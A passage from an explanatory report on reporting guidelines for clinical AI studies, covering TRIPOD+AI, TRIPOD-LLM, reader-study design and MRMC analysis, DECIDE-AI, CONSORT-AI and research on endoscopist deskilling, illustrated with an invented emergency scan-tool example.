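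Only one of these audits, Singh's (2025) *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, compares papers from before and after the guideline. Singh read 522 abstracts on AI prediction models in orthopaedics, 214 from the 18 months before the guideline was published and 308 from the 18 months after, and found no significant change in any of the four items checked. The share of abstracts that gave confidence intervals went from 18.7% to 16.6%, and the share that gave both the number of patients and the number of outcomes went from 32.7% to 39.9%. Singh scored every abstract alone, and many authors in the later group must have finished their studies before the guideline appeared. The comparison also doesn't cover whether abstracts identify the model's intended users, because the TRIPOD+AI checklist for abstracts doesn't include this item, so even a compliant abstract may not say who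 is supposed to use the model.

Some of the gap between 28% and 60% may come from differences in scoring. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues, December 2025) provides a standard scoring tool that breaks the checklist into 136 elements, with separate forms for development papers, evaluation papers and papers that do both. Audits that use it should be easier to compare, and the separate forms should keep auditors from marking down an evaluation paper for leaving out item 27b.

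A completed checklist doesn't guarantee that the paper contains the information. The checklist for *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026), a study of heart transplant models, has only "None" for item 27a. Collins and colleagues advise authors who cannot address an item to say clearly that the information is unknown or irrelevant, and "None" could mean either. A reviewer who sees an entry like this can ask the authors what a clinician should do when a value is missing.

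### Language models: TRIPOD-LLM

Collins and colleagues did not consider large language models when they developed TRIPOD+AI, though they thought many of its principles would carry over. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) extends it to these models. TRIPOD-LLM has 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 32 apply to every study. Whether the others apply depends on the model's task, such as summarising records or answering questions, and on which of four designs the study uses: work on new methods, development of a model, evaluation of an existing model, or evaluation in a healthcare setting.

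TRIPOD-LLM requires authors to describe a language model's intended use twice. Item 3b covers the target population, the place in the care pathway and the intended users. Item 19d covers the intended input, the end user and the level of autonomy or human oversight. For an invented chatbot version of the scan tool, the entry might be: "The physician reads the answer and places any order; the chatbot cannot order a scan." This shows who is meant to be in charge, but no item covers whether physicians read the answers with any care.

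Subitems 19e and 19f of TRIPOD-LLM repeat the TRIPOD+AI questions about poor input data and users' expertise, but unlike the TRIPOD+AI versions, they apply to evaluations. Authors who test somebody else's language model therefore have to say what expertise its users need, unless they decide that the question doesn't apply, which both subitems allow by beginning with "if applicable".

TRIPOD-LLM covers human evaluators in more detail than users. A language model's answer is often free text with no single correct version. Automatic scores mostly measure how closely the wording matches a reference text, so they can miss an invented fact or a dangerous omission, and researchers therefore ask people to grade the answers. Under item 7d, every study should report the graders' qualifications, any instructions they received, relevant demographic details and how far they agreed with one another. Items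 8a to 8c cover the people who labelled the data, including their number, their experience and the share of the data labelled by more than one person. Under item 7b, studies that evaluate a model should also report how its scores relate to the task it will do in practice and, where applicable, to human judgements of the text.

These graders usually see the answers after the fact and have no patient to treat. If five emergency physicians rated the invented chatbot's answers as good advice, the report would describe those five carefully, but their ratings would not show what another physician would do with that advice during a shift.

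Under TRIPOD-LLM, researchers who use prompts report how they designed and selected them (item 9a) and what data they used to develop them (9b). Item 6c covers how they generated the text, including settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. Oddly, 6c applies to three of the designs but not to evaluation in a healthcare setting. The designs can overlap, so researchers running a hospital study can close this gap by also treating it as an ordinary evaluation. Like CHART's, the items on prompts suit text that researchers wrote in advance, so researchers who want readers to see the questions that physicians typed have to add them on their own initiative.

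Gallifant and colleagues' example of a study of a conversational model is the trial by Goh and colleagues, which compared physicians with and without a chatbot. Yet researchers could complete TRIPOD-LLM for such a trial without giving the number of physicians, their experience or their results without the chatbot. Item 7e covers how they compared the model's performance with that of humans, not how they compared people using the model with people working without it. They would need CONSORT-AI to report those details and that comparison.

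TRIPOD-LLM is a living guideline, which its developers planned to keep revising. An expert panel was to meet every three months to consider new research and public comments, and could change, merge, split or retire items. Gallifant and colleagues warn that the checklist in the article will probably go out of date, and they direct authors to the project's website for the current version. The January 2025 version still seems to be in use. A supplement to a 2026 paper reproduces its form, and the EQUATOR Network entry lists no later version, though that entry was last updated two days after the article came out. Authors should check the website before they submit and, as Gallifant and colleagues request, cite the version they used.

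Using the wrong TRIPOD guideline can change how a paper is judged. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a 2026 review, used TRIPOD+AI to score nine studies in which language models extracted information from breast cancer pathology reports. Eight were marked down for not mentioning patient and public involvement, an item that applies to every study in TRIPOD+AI. TRIPOD-LLM applies that item only to evaluations in healthcare settings, but it would have added items on prompts and on the people who labelled the reports.

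## Reporting a reader study: the same cases judged with and without AI

Investigators usually run a reader study next to find out what clinicians would do with a tool's advice. The clinicians (the "readers") judge the same cases with and without AI, and the investigators compare their judgements with a reference standard, the best available answer for each case. For the invented scan tool, ten emergency physicians review the records of 200 past visits and decide for each one whether they would order a scan.

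Since reader studies have no reporting guideline of their own, much of the detailed advice comes from regulators. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), covers software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images. It excludes software that offers a diagnosis or flags urgent cases, and it would not cover the invented scan tool either, but most of its points about study design apply to any reader study.

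### Three designs

In a sequential design, the physician judges a case without AI and records a decision, then sees the AI's advice and records a second decision. Because both decisions come from one person minutes apart, day-to-day changes in that person's judgement hardly affect the comparison. The design suits software that clinicians are supposed to consult only after reaching their own decision.

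Readers also have more time with the case before the second decision, which might improve it even if the advice were useless. Physicians who know that advice is coming may put less effort into the first decision, as perhaps they did in the nephrology trial, and this makes the AI look more helpful than it is. The FDA suggests withholding the advice for a random share of cases and revealing which ones only after the reader has recorded the first decision. Investigators draw these cases separately for each reader, so that every case still gets an AI-assisted reading from someone.

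A crossover design separates each physician's two judgments of a case in time. Investigators randomly split the cases into halves A and B. In the first session, each physician judges half A without AI and half B with it. After a gap long enough for memories to fade, the physician judges all the cases again with the conditions swapped. This design suits software that shows its output from the start.

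Swapping the halves cancels any effect of the session. Suppose the invented physicians are right 76% of the time without the tool and 80% with it in the first session, and that practice adds 4 points to both figures in the second. Averaged over both sessions, they score 78% without the tool and 82% with it, a difference equal to the true gain of 4 points. If they had judged every case without the tool in the first session and with it in the second, the comparison would have been between 76% and 84%, and the gain would have appeared to be 8 points.

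The main weakness of a crossover is that physicians may remember cases, and one who remembers a patient and what the tool advised is no longer working unaided. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions and asks for data to justify any other gap, though it says longer gaps may be advisable. That advice concerns images, and an unusual patient story may be easier to remember than one mammogram among hundreds. Authors should therefore report the length of the gap, and could ask readers at the end which cases they recognised.

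With separate groups, some readers have the AI and others don't. Nobody sees a case twice, so memory and order don't matter, but differences between the groups affect the result. If the invented study had five physicians per group, one whose accuracy was 20 points higher than the others' would raise the group's average by 4 points, as much as the tool does. For a given number of cases, a fully crossed study, in which every reader judges every case under both conditions, has the most statistical power. Separate groups may be the only practical choice when patients are arriving in real time. Authors then need to show, ideally in a flow chart, how they assigned readers and cases to the groups.

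The FDA usually expects the condition without AI to be the clinician's ordinary reading. For software intended as a second reader, it also accepts a comparison with two clinicians reading each image. The choice of comparison can affect the result, because software that outperforms one radiologist may not outperform two.

### Cases and readers that differ from practice

In the invented hospital, 10% of patients need a scan, so a random sample of 200 visits would include only about 20 patients who need one. Investigators therefore usually enrich the set, which means including more patients with the condition than they would see in practice. Suppose the invented set has 100 patients who needed a scan and 100 who didn't.

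Enrichment distorts some results. On the 2,000 past records, the tool advised a scan for 810 patients, of whom 180 (22%) needed one. With the same error rates, it would advise a scan for 125 of the 200 enriched cases, of whom 90 (72%) would need one. A paper that reported the 72% without the case mix would badly mislead a hospital. The tool's sensitivity (the share of patients needing a scan for whom it advises one) and specificity (the share of other patients for whom it advises against one) are the same in both sets.

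Even the sensitivity and specificity of human readers can change. Readers who notice that half the cases are positive may order more scans, an effect the FDA calls context bias. They may also be less careful than usual because no patient's care depends on their answers, or more careful because somebody is scoring them. No analysis can remove these effects afterwards, but authors can at least report the proportion of positive cases and what they told the readers about it.

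Some investigators choose difficult cases, in what the FDA calls a stress test. This is efficient because easy cases provide little information. But if the AI helps most with difficult cases, the study will overstate its benefit in ordinary work. The FDA accepts stress tests but advises against choosing cases by how well the software performed on them.

The choice of readers can bias the result. Ten physicians from one department may share habits and training that other users lack. A paper should therefore report where the readers worked, how experienced they were and how the investigators recruited them.

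### Why 2,000 readings are not 2,000 results

If ten physicians each judge 200 cases with and without AI, the study has 2,000 readings in each condition. These readings are not independent, because some cases are hard for everyone and some physicians gain more from AI than others. The reported uncertainty has to reflect that the physicians are a sample of all those who might use the tool, and that the cases are a sample of all the patients they might see.

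For each reader and case, score the effect of the tool as 1 if the physician was right only with it, −1 if right only without it, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gain in accuracy. With $R$ readers and $C$ cases in a fully crossed study, a simple model gives its variance as

$$\frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_C^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{RC}$$

where $\sigma_R$ measures how much the gain varies between readers, $\sigma_C$ how much it varies between cases, and $\sigma_E$ the variation that remains. The number of readings, $RC$, divides only the last term.

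Suppose $\sigma_R$ is 0.05, $\sigma_C$ is 0.20 and $\sigma_E$ is 0.40 in the invented study. Treating all 2,000 readings as independent would give a standard error of 1.0 percentage point and a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 6 points around the gain of 4. The formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points and an interval from −0.5 to 8.5. Because this interval includes zero, the study does not establish whether the tool helps. Its 2,000 readings carry about as much information as 380 independent ones. Even with an unlimited number of cases, ten readers would leave a standard error of 1.6 points.

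The usual remedy is a multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) analysis, which estimates these sources of variation from the data. The Obuchowski–Rockette and Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz methods are two common versions. Authors should say whether the analysis treated the readers as a random sample or as fixed. A fixed-reader analysis drops the first term, which in the invented study gives an interval of 0.7 to 7.3 points. That interval excludes zero, but it applies only to these ten physicians. Differences between readers matter less when the effect is large. In the fetal ultrasound study, AI added 34 points to the share of abnormal findings that 13 readers caught, and either analysis would probably show a benefit.

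MRMC analyses most often compare the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen patient with the condition as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A paper normally gives each reader's AUC with and without AI, and the average difference with its confidence interval. Readers have to rate their suspicion on a scale, such as 1 to 100, because a yes-or-no answer gives only one point on the curve.

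The AUC can miss changes in clinicians' decisions. If the tool made every physician more willing to order a scan, sensitivity would rise and specificity would fall, but the AUC might not change. The FDA therefore recommends an ROC measure as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. Sensitivity and specificity should come from an explicit decision, such as whether to call the patient back, and not from a cut-off that the investigators apply to the ratings later. A reader can make the decision first and then give a rating consistent with it. If the software marks a location, the analysis may also need to count whether the reader found the correct one.

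### What STARD-AI and CLAIM cover

STARD is the general guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025), published in September 2025, adds 18 new or modified items to the 2015 checklist. Sounderajah and colleagues encourage authors to describe how they handled their datasets, the AI test and how they evaluated it, and whether and how they considered algorithmic bias and fairness.

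The 2015 items remain the basis, and several suit a reader study well. Under the version that the EQUATOR Network distributes, authors report the intended use and clinical role of the index test (the test under study), what clinical information its readers had, and whether the people who set the reference standard knew the index test's result. If the people who decided which invented patients needed a scan had seen the tool's advice, their answers might lean towards it and make the tool look more accurate than it is.

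In a reader study, the scan tool alone, the physician alone and the physician with the tool are separate index tests. Authors who use STARD-AI should describe all three and report the accuracy of each. For the physician with the tool, a full description includes what the screen showed, when the advice appeared and whether the physician could change an earlier answer.

The *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* is for studies of AI that reads images. Tejani, Klontzas, Gatti and colleagues (2024) revised it after a two-round Delphi survey that 72 panel members completed. Study authors mark each of the new version's 44 items "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and give a reason for the last two. They also describe how the images were acquired. Tejani and colleagues prefer "reference standard" to "ground truth" because the expert label may be uncertain. They discourage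 "validation", which machine learning researchers and doctors understand differently, in favour of "internal testing" and "external testing".

Five CLAIM items cover the reference standard. Authors describe how they defined it and why they chose that method. They give the number, qualifications, instructions and training of the annotators who labelled the images. They also describe how the test set was labelled, and how far the annotators agreed with one another and with their own repeated labels.

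No CLAIM item covers clinicians who read images with the AI's output, and the items on performance are about the model. A report of a reader study could therefore satisfy all 44 items without giving the number of readers, their experience or their accuracy without AI. Readers can also be confused with annotators, since both may be radiologists looking at the same images. The readers' judgements are scored against the right answers, which the annotators define. The FDA recommends that nobody do both jobs. A thorough paper describes the readers in as much detail as CLAIM requires for the annotators.

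### What regulators expect

The FDA recommends that a company fix its hypotheses, success criteria and statistical plan before the study starts, and justify the number of readers as well as the number of cases. The company should also describe the readers' qualifications and training, which should use cases from outside the test set. If it tests a new version of the software on old cases, it should control who sees the results and recruit new readers, because both software and readers can become tuned to cases used before.

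The FDA's guidance is not binding, and a company may propose another approach. But the regulation behind it requires makers of medical image analysers, which include software for finding breast cancer on mammograms, to show that the device improves readers' performance. Showing that the device performs well on its own isn't enough. The FDA still lists the September 2022 version of the guidance as final.

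Companies have often struggled with these tests. *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* (Carey, 2026) describes the agency's refusal in April 2026 to exempt several types of radiology AI from review before sale. The FDA reviewed several years of cleared devices under one product code and found that it had put every application on hold at some stage, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing. Performance testing includes standalone tests, so this finding doesn't show how often reader studies were at fault. The agency also rejected the argument that radiologists would easily notice if a change made the software worse. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to learn whether the software was right.

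In October 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly issued *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, a set of ten guiding principles. Under principle 7, developers of a model with a "human in the loop" should focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not only on the model in isolation. Principle 8 is that tests should take account of the clinical environment and of use by the team.

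The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published a fuller version of the principles in January 2025 as *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025). Principle 7 calls for assessing the device in the setting where people will use it and considering factors such as users' skills and expertise, their understanding of the output and its limitations, possible over-reliance, and foreseeable misuse. A reader study can measure some of these, including over-reliance, but it uses prepared cases in a quiet room rather than the intended setting. The principles don't specify a study design or how large a gain the team has to show. The IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from April 2026, builds on them.

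The rules are less settled for chatbots and other generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on such devices and asked for comments on topics including how to evaluate them before they go on sale.

### A thin report and what it leaves out

Suppose the investigators in the invented study published only this: "Ten emergency physicians judged 200 cases with and without the tool. Accuracy rose from 78% to 82% (p < 0.001)." The table lists what a reviewer should ask for, with invented answers.

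| Missing detail | Invented answer | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Crossover, with random halves and five weeks between sessions | FDA |
| Readers | Ten physicians from four hospitals, with 2 to 18 years' experience; all finished both sessions | FDA |
| Training | Twenty practice cases, none from the test set | FDA |
| Cases | 100 patients who needed a scan and 100 who didn't, drawn at random from one hospital's records; readers did not know the proportions | FDA |
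| Reference standard | Two other emergency physicians judged the full records and agreed on 184 cases; a third settled the rest | FDA, CLAIM, STARD |
| Information available | Notes and test results up to the time of the decision; in the AI condition, the tool's advice from the start | STARD |
| Analysis | MRMC, with readers and cases as random samples; name and version of the software | FDA |

The choice of analysis changes the conclusion. If the investigators treated the 2,000 readings as independent, they would get a p-value below 0.001. With the MRMC analysis, the confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 8.5 points, and the p-value would be about 0.1.

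The report also gives only overall accuracy. Suppose that sensitivity rose from 80% to 90% with the tool, while specificity fell from 76% to 74%. In the study, where half the patients needed a scan, overall accuracy rose from 78% to 82%. In a hospital where 10% need one, it would fall from 76.4% to 75.6%, but the tool might still be worth having. Among 1,000 such patients, physicians using it would order 10 more necessary scans and 18 more unnecessary ones. That is 1.8 unnecessary scans for each necessary one, and the invented panel was prepared to accept 19. Readers can work this out from sensitivity and specificity, but not from the two accuracy figures alone.

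Because wrong advice can mislead clinicians, a good report would also separate the cases by whether the tool's advice was right. In the invented study, the tool was right on 155 cases and wrong on 45. With its advice, the physicians' accuracy rose from 83% to 93% on the cases it got right and fell from 60% to 44% on those it got wrong. The overall gain of 4 points is the net result of these two changes, so an updated version of the tool that made different mistakes could turn it into a loss.

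## Reporting the first use with real patients: DECIDE-AI

In a reader study, physicians can try the invented scan tool on prepared cases without affecting anyone's care. In an early live evaluation, the tool's advice helps determine who gets a scan. Physicians may ignore that advice on a busy shift, or read it beside the wrong patient's notes. DECIDE-AI is the guideline for reporting this stage. Ten of its 27 items are general, such as stating the study's objectives and funding. The other 17 are specific to AI, and Vasey and colleagues divided them into 28 subitems. About a dozen of these concern the clinicians.

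### A guideline for a stage of testing

Unlike CONSORT-AI, which covers randomised trials, DECIDE-AI covers a stage of research, early live evaluation. Researchers can run this evaluation in several ways, including as a cohort study or a controlled trial without randomisation. Vasey and colleagues found that no existing guideline fitted all these designs or covered everything that matters while a system is new, when developers may still be changing the software and users are still learning it. A report of a cohort study could follow STROBE and never mention an update made halfway through. Under DECIDE-AI's item 11, researchers report each change, when and why they made it, and whether the results changed afterwards.

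The idea of organising a guideline by stage came partly from surgery. The IDEAL framework for testing new operations has early stages in which surgeons refine the technique and researchers track how each surgeon improves with practice. Vasey's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Early development of decision support systems based on artificial intelligence*, describes how DECIDE-AI came about and reports some resistance to organising a guideline this way. The developers responded by including general items that fit any study design and letting authors add the guideline for their own design. DECIDE-AI does not cover shadow mode, long-term monitoring, or systems that work without a clinician's supervision.

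The consensus group also discussed at length whether clinicians count as study participants. It decided that they do, because investigators collect data about them, such as their reasons for rejecting advice, and could reasonably ask for their consent. Clinicians' experience can also affect how well the system works. The checklist therefore has parallel subitems for patients and users, covering how investigators recruited them and decided how many to include, and what their characteristics were. The mix of experts may have contributed to the decision to count clinicians as participants, as 14 of the 123 respondents to the first survey round were human factors specialists, a field that isn't among those reported for the TRIPOD+AI survey.

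### Who the users were and what they saw

Each item comes with an explanation but no example of good reporting. Vasey writes that the developers couldn't find a satisfactory published example for every item and didn't want to make any up. The examples here come from an invented study. In it, one emergency department tries the scan tool for eight weeks before the trial, and eight physicians see 400 eligible patients.

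| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| 3b, recruitment | The investigators invited all 14 physicians who worked at least two shifts a week. Eight agreed, enough to have a user on most shifts; four of the other six gave lack of time as the reason |
| 3c, training | A ten-minute demonstration and five practice cases, none of them in the results |
| 4c, output | A box beside the patient's record displays "scan" or "don't scan", with no probability or reasons; the paper includes a screenshot |
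| 5b, final decision | The physician records a provisional decision, opens the advice and then decides; a consultant must approve a trainee's order |
| 7, human factors methods | An observer watched each physician for one shift, including patients with no tenderness grade, and interviewed them afterwards; all eight completed the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey |
| 9b, user characteristics | Three trainees and five consultants, with 1 to 22 years' experience; two had used similar software |

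Item 3b covers how the investigators recruited users, who was eligible and how they decided how many to include. A good entry also gives the number who declined, because volunteers may be keener on new software than their colleagues. Item 3c covers user training, whose length and content matter because a hospital that offers less training may get worse results.

For item 4c, Vasey and colleagues suggest including an image. It should be a screenshot of the version that physicians used, and the text should state whether they could see the AI's advice before reaching their own decision.

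Under item 5b, authors describe when the advice was given, who made the final decision, and how. In an earlier draft, they were to report who was responsible for the decision, who isn't always the person who made it. In the invented department, a trainee might decide to order a scan while the consultant is responsible for it, so a good entry names both.

Item 7 covers the human factors methods, the users and the use cases (the situations in which the investigators studied the tool). If the observer had watched only straightforward patients, readers would learn little from the study about what physicians do when the tool gives no advice.

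The draft of item 9b listed users' specialty, seniority and previous experience with digital support, along with the number of users and centres. The consensus group removed the list to make the item less prescriptive, so "eight emergency physicians" might now be enough to comply. Authors would do better to report everything on the draft list.

### What the users did

Item 10a covers users' exposure to the system, how often they used it and whether they used it as intended, which Vasey's draft called reach, dose and fidelity. In the invented study, eight of the 14 intended physicians used the tool (reach). They opened the advice for 320 of the 400 patients (dose), and for 256 of those they first recorded a provisional decision, as instructed (fidelity). The last two counts come from the interaction log. Without them, a reader might take the results for all 400 patients as the effect of the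 advice, although nobody looked at it for 80 of them.

Item 10b covers significant changes to the clinical workflow (the staff's series of tasks) or the care pathway (the steps a patient goes through). If nurses started grading tenderness at the front desk so that the advice would be ready sooner, the workflow would have changed, and this could affect the advice if nurses and physicians grade differently. If some patients then went for a scan before a physician had examined them, the care pathway would have changed too.

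Item 12 covers agreement between users and the system, their reasons for departing from its advice, and occasions when they changed their minds because of it. In the invented study, the final decision matched the advice for 272 of the 320 patients (85%), but little of this agreement was due to the tool. Physicians recorded provisional decisions for 256 patients, and 196 of these already matched the advice. In the other 60 cases, physicians switched to the advice in 28 and kept their own decision in 32. The tool therefore changed about one in nine of the provisional decisions.

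A good entry for item 12 also breaks down the 48 cases in which physicians didn't follow the advice. They rejected "scan" 30 times and "don't scan" 18 times. In 15 cases the patient had recently had a scan elsewhere, in 12 the patient preferred to wait or refused, and in nine the physician had noticed something the tool doesn't consider. For the other 12, nobody recorded a reason. The tool could be changed to check for recent scans elsewhere.

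Item 13a covers errors in the advice, in the software or hardware, and in what users do. Authors give the rate of errors, their apparent causes, whether they could be corrected and any significant potential effect on patients. For example, they might report that the box displayed the previous patient's advice four times because the page hadn't refreshed, that physicians noticed three of these, that the fourth patient had an unnecessary scan, and that the hospital fixed the fault in week three. Wrong advice is harder to count. If the tool and the physician both wrongly decide against a scan, the mistake may be discovered only when the patient returns, so authors should report how long they followed patients and how many they lost track of. Item 13b covers any harm or risk to patients.

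Item 14a covers usability, meaning how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular users can reach their goals with the tool in a particular setting. The draft specified time to complete a task, an evaluation of the display and user satisfaction, but the final item calls for recognised standards or frameworks, which allows other methods. The consensus group moved workload from the checklist into the explanation of this item, and left out trust because it had no accepted measure.

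Item 14b covers learning curves, which plot a user's performance against experience. For their first ten patients, the invented physicians might take a median of 95 seconds to decide after opening the advice, then 60 seconds for the next ten and 40 seconds after that. A good entry shows each physician's curve, since an average could hide someone who never got faster. It also marks the software fix in week three, so that readers don't mistake its effect for learning.

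Some experts thought the checklist demanded too much for one paper. Vasey and colleagues replied that it governs reporting, so authors can comply with item 14b by stating that they didn't evaluate learning curves and giving a reason. This is fair for a reporting guideline, but it means a completed checklist doesn't show that anyone studied the users.

### Comparison groups are optional

DECIDE-AI mentions comparison groups only in its general item on main results, with the qualifier "if applicable". Most of the studies that Vasey and colleagues found while preparing the guideline had a comparison group, usually the same clinicians working without AI. The consensus group accepted that a comparison can help in planning a later trial, for instance by suggesting how large an effect to expect. But it thought comparisons were often unnecessary for checking safety and human factors. It also thought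 that small studies can seldom show whether care improved, and that existing data can often provide the results for care without AI.

The invented department's 400 patients illustrate the point about size. If the department had used the tool for 200 of them, and scan rates were 35% with it and 40% without, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −14.5 to +4.5 percentage points. Allowing for differences between physicians would usually make the interval wider.

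The argument from existing data is weaker. Comparing with the department's scan rate from the year before has the same problems as any before-and-after study, and the eight volunteers may always have ordered fewer scans than their colleagues. The paper could check this by reporting the same eight physicians' rates from that year.

The consensus group also rejected, by nine votes to three, a draft item on the results of the AI system alone. Collecting these results isn't always practical, and some members feared that they would distract from the human decisions that affect patients. Authors still describe or cite the system's earlier performance under item 4a, but that comes from other patients. A compliant report may therefore give results only for clinicians with AI, without results for the clinicians alone or the AI alone on comparable patients. The investigators in the invented example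 could fill part of this gap with little extra work by reporting what the tool would have advised for the 80 patients whose physicians never opened it.

### What happened to the Polish endoscopists

Comparing the same clinicians with and without AI assumes that working with AI doesn't change how they work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, tested this assumption at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

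Late in 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on it was switched on for some days and off for others, as part of a randomised trial. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at the examinations done without AI and compared 795 from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to allow time for the doctors to get used to it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

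The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patient characteristics, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but this change was not statistically significant, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported that the detection rate fell at all four centres but by very different amounts.

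Something other than AI may explain the drop. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the study was not randomised, covered short periods and took place in a single country, so seasonal effects, longer trends or a changing mix of patients could have played a part. Patients examined afterwards had a median age of 59 instead of 62, and adenomas are less common in younger people. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods, so adjustment for it could only be partial.

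Other critics accepted the drop but disputed its meaning. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. They argue that this is unsafe only if hospitals let unaided skills lapse, and they recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI. The Polish data came from written examination records, which can't show where the doctors were looking. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

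The reply also contains a warning about using the same clinicians as their own comparison group. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, a trial that compares them with and without AI will exaggerate the benefit. Suppose the invented physicians were 78% accurate before the tool arrived, and afterwards are 80% accurate with it and 74% without it. A comparison then would show a gain of 6 points, although the tool had raised their accuracy by only 2.

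A later Norwegian trial did not find a statistically significant decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. They measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm. Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The change from before AI to after its removal was not statistically significant in either group.

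The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but allows a smaller one. The evidence from the less experienced group is weaker because three of its seven members did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and on average about 17 months separated the first phase from the last, long enough for ordinary learning to offset a loss of skill.

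The Norwegian paper includes details that belong under DECIDE-AI's items on exposure and learning. The investigators advised doctors to switch the software on while withdrawing the camera, but two reported keeping it on throughout. The paper also gives each doctor's results in each phase. Three of the experienced doctors improved between the first and last phases and three got worse, a difference that is not visible in the group averages.

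The 734 AI-assisted examinations counted in the Polish study after AI was introduced come to about 39 per doctor if shared evenly. That is little exposure for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, though they may have used AI in more examinations in the wider trial. A count for each doctor would let readers check whether performance fell most among those who used AI most. Item 14b doesn't specify performance without the system, so early studies should also report that, measured before users first see the system's advice and again at the end.

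### How closely published studies follow DECIDE-AI

Before developing DECIDE-AI, Vasey reviewed 37 studies of how decision support affected clinicians' diagnoses and found that few had investigated human factors. In the 2023 thesis, Vasey called the guideline's effect on reporting an open question and proposed comparing manuscripts from before and after their authors used the checklist. Sixteen experts had checked the draft for clarity and applicability, but nobody had tried it on an ongoing study.

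Reviewers have since begun to score published papers against DECIDE-AI. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* gives each paper an overall score and separate scores for the AI-specific and generic items. The separate scores are useful because a paper can do well on the generic items, such as objectives and conflicts of interest, without describing any users. But the AI-specific score still combines items on users with items on the software and data, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a paper failed to describe the clinicians.

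*Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found only six eligible studies among 5,987 citations. It used DECIDE-AI to assess their quality, although the guideline is not meant to measure quality.

Scores also depend on which studies the reviewers include. A test of software on stored images has no users, so its report would fail nearly every item about users, even if it omitted nothing. In an audit of early live evaluations, the most useful result would be a count, for each item about users, of the papers that studied the matter, the papers that stated they hadn't, and the papers that didn't mention it.

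## Reporting a randomised trial: SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI and CONSORT 2025

The hypothetical eight-week study followed physicians using the scan tool with 400 patients, too few to show whether the tool changed care. To find out, the investigators run the full trial, randomising 80 physicians from four emergency departments. Each physician sees 25 patients.

Investigators use SPIRIT-AI to write a trial's protocol and CONSORT-AI to report its results. Both guidelines came out of the same survey and meeting. SPIRIT-AI has 15 items, listed in *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020). Fourteen match the CONSORT-AI items but are written in the future tense. The other covers existing evidence for the AI system, including whether that evidence comes from a similar use, setting and group of patients.

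CONSORT-AI's 14 items are additions to the general CONSORT checklist, so authors complete both. Liu and colleagues wrote them to fit CONSORT 2010, which CONSORT 2025 has since replaced. The table lists the closest place for each item in CONSORT 2025.

| CONSORT-AI item | What authors report | Closest CONSORT 2025 item |
|---|---|---|
| 1a,b (i) | In the title or abstract, that the intervention involves AI, and the type of model | 1a, 1b |
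| 1a,b (ii) | In the title or abstract, the intended use | 1a, 1b |
| 2a (i) | Purpose, place in the patient's care and intended users | 6 |
| 4a (i) | Which participants were eligible | 12a |
| 4a (ii) | Which input data were eligible, such as scans above a minimum quality | 12a |
| 4b | How the AI system fitted into the trial sites | 11 |
| 5 (i) | Version of the algorithm | 13 |
| 5 (ii) | How the investigators obtained and selected the input data | 13 |
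| 5 (iii) | What they did about poor or missing input data | 13 |
| 5 (iv) | Whether people handled the input data, and what expertise they needed | 13 |
| 5 (v) | The output | 13 |
| 5 (vi) | How the output contributed to decisions | 13, 24a |
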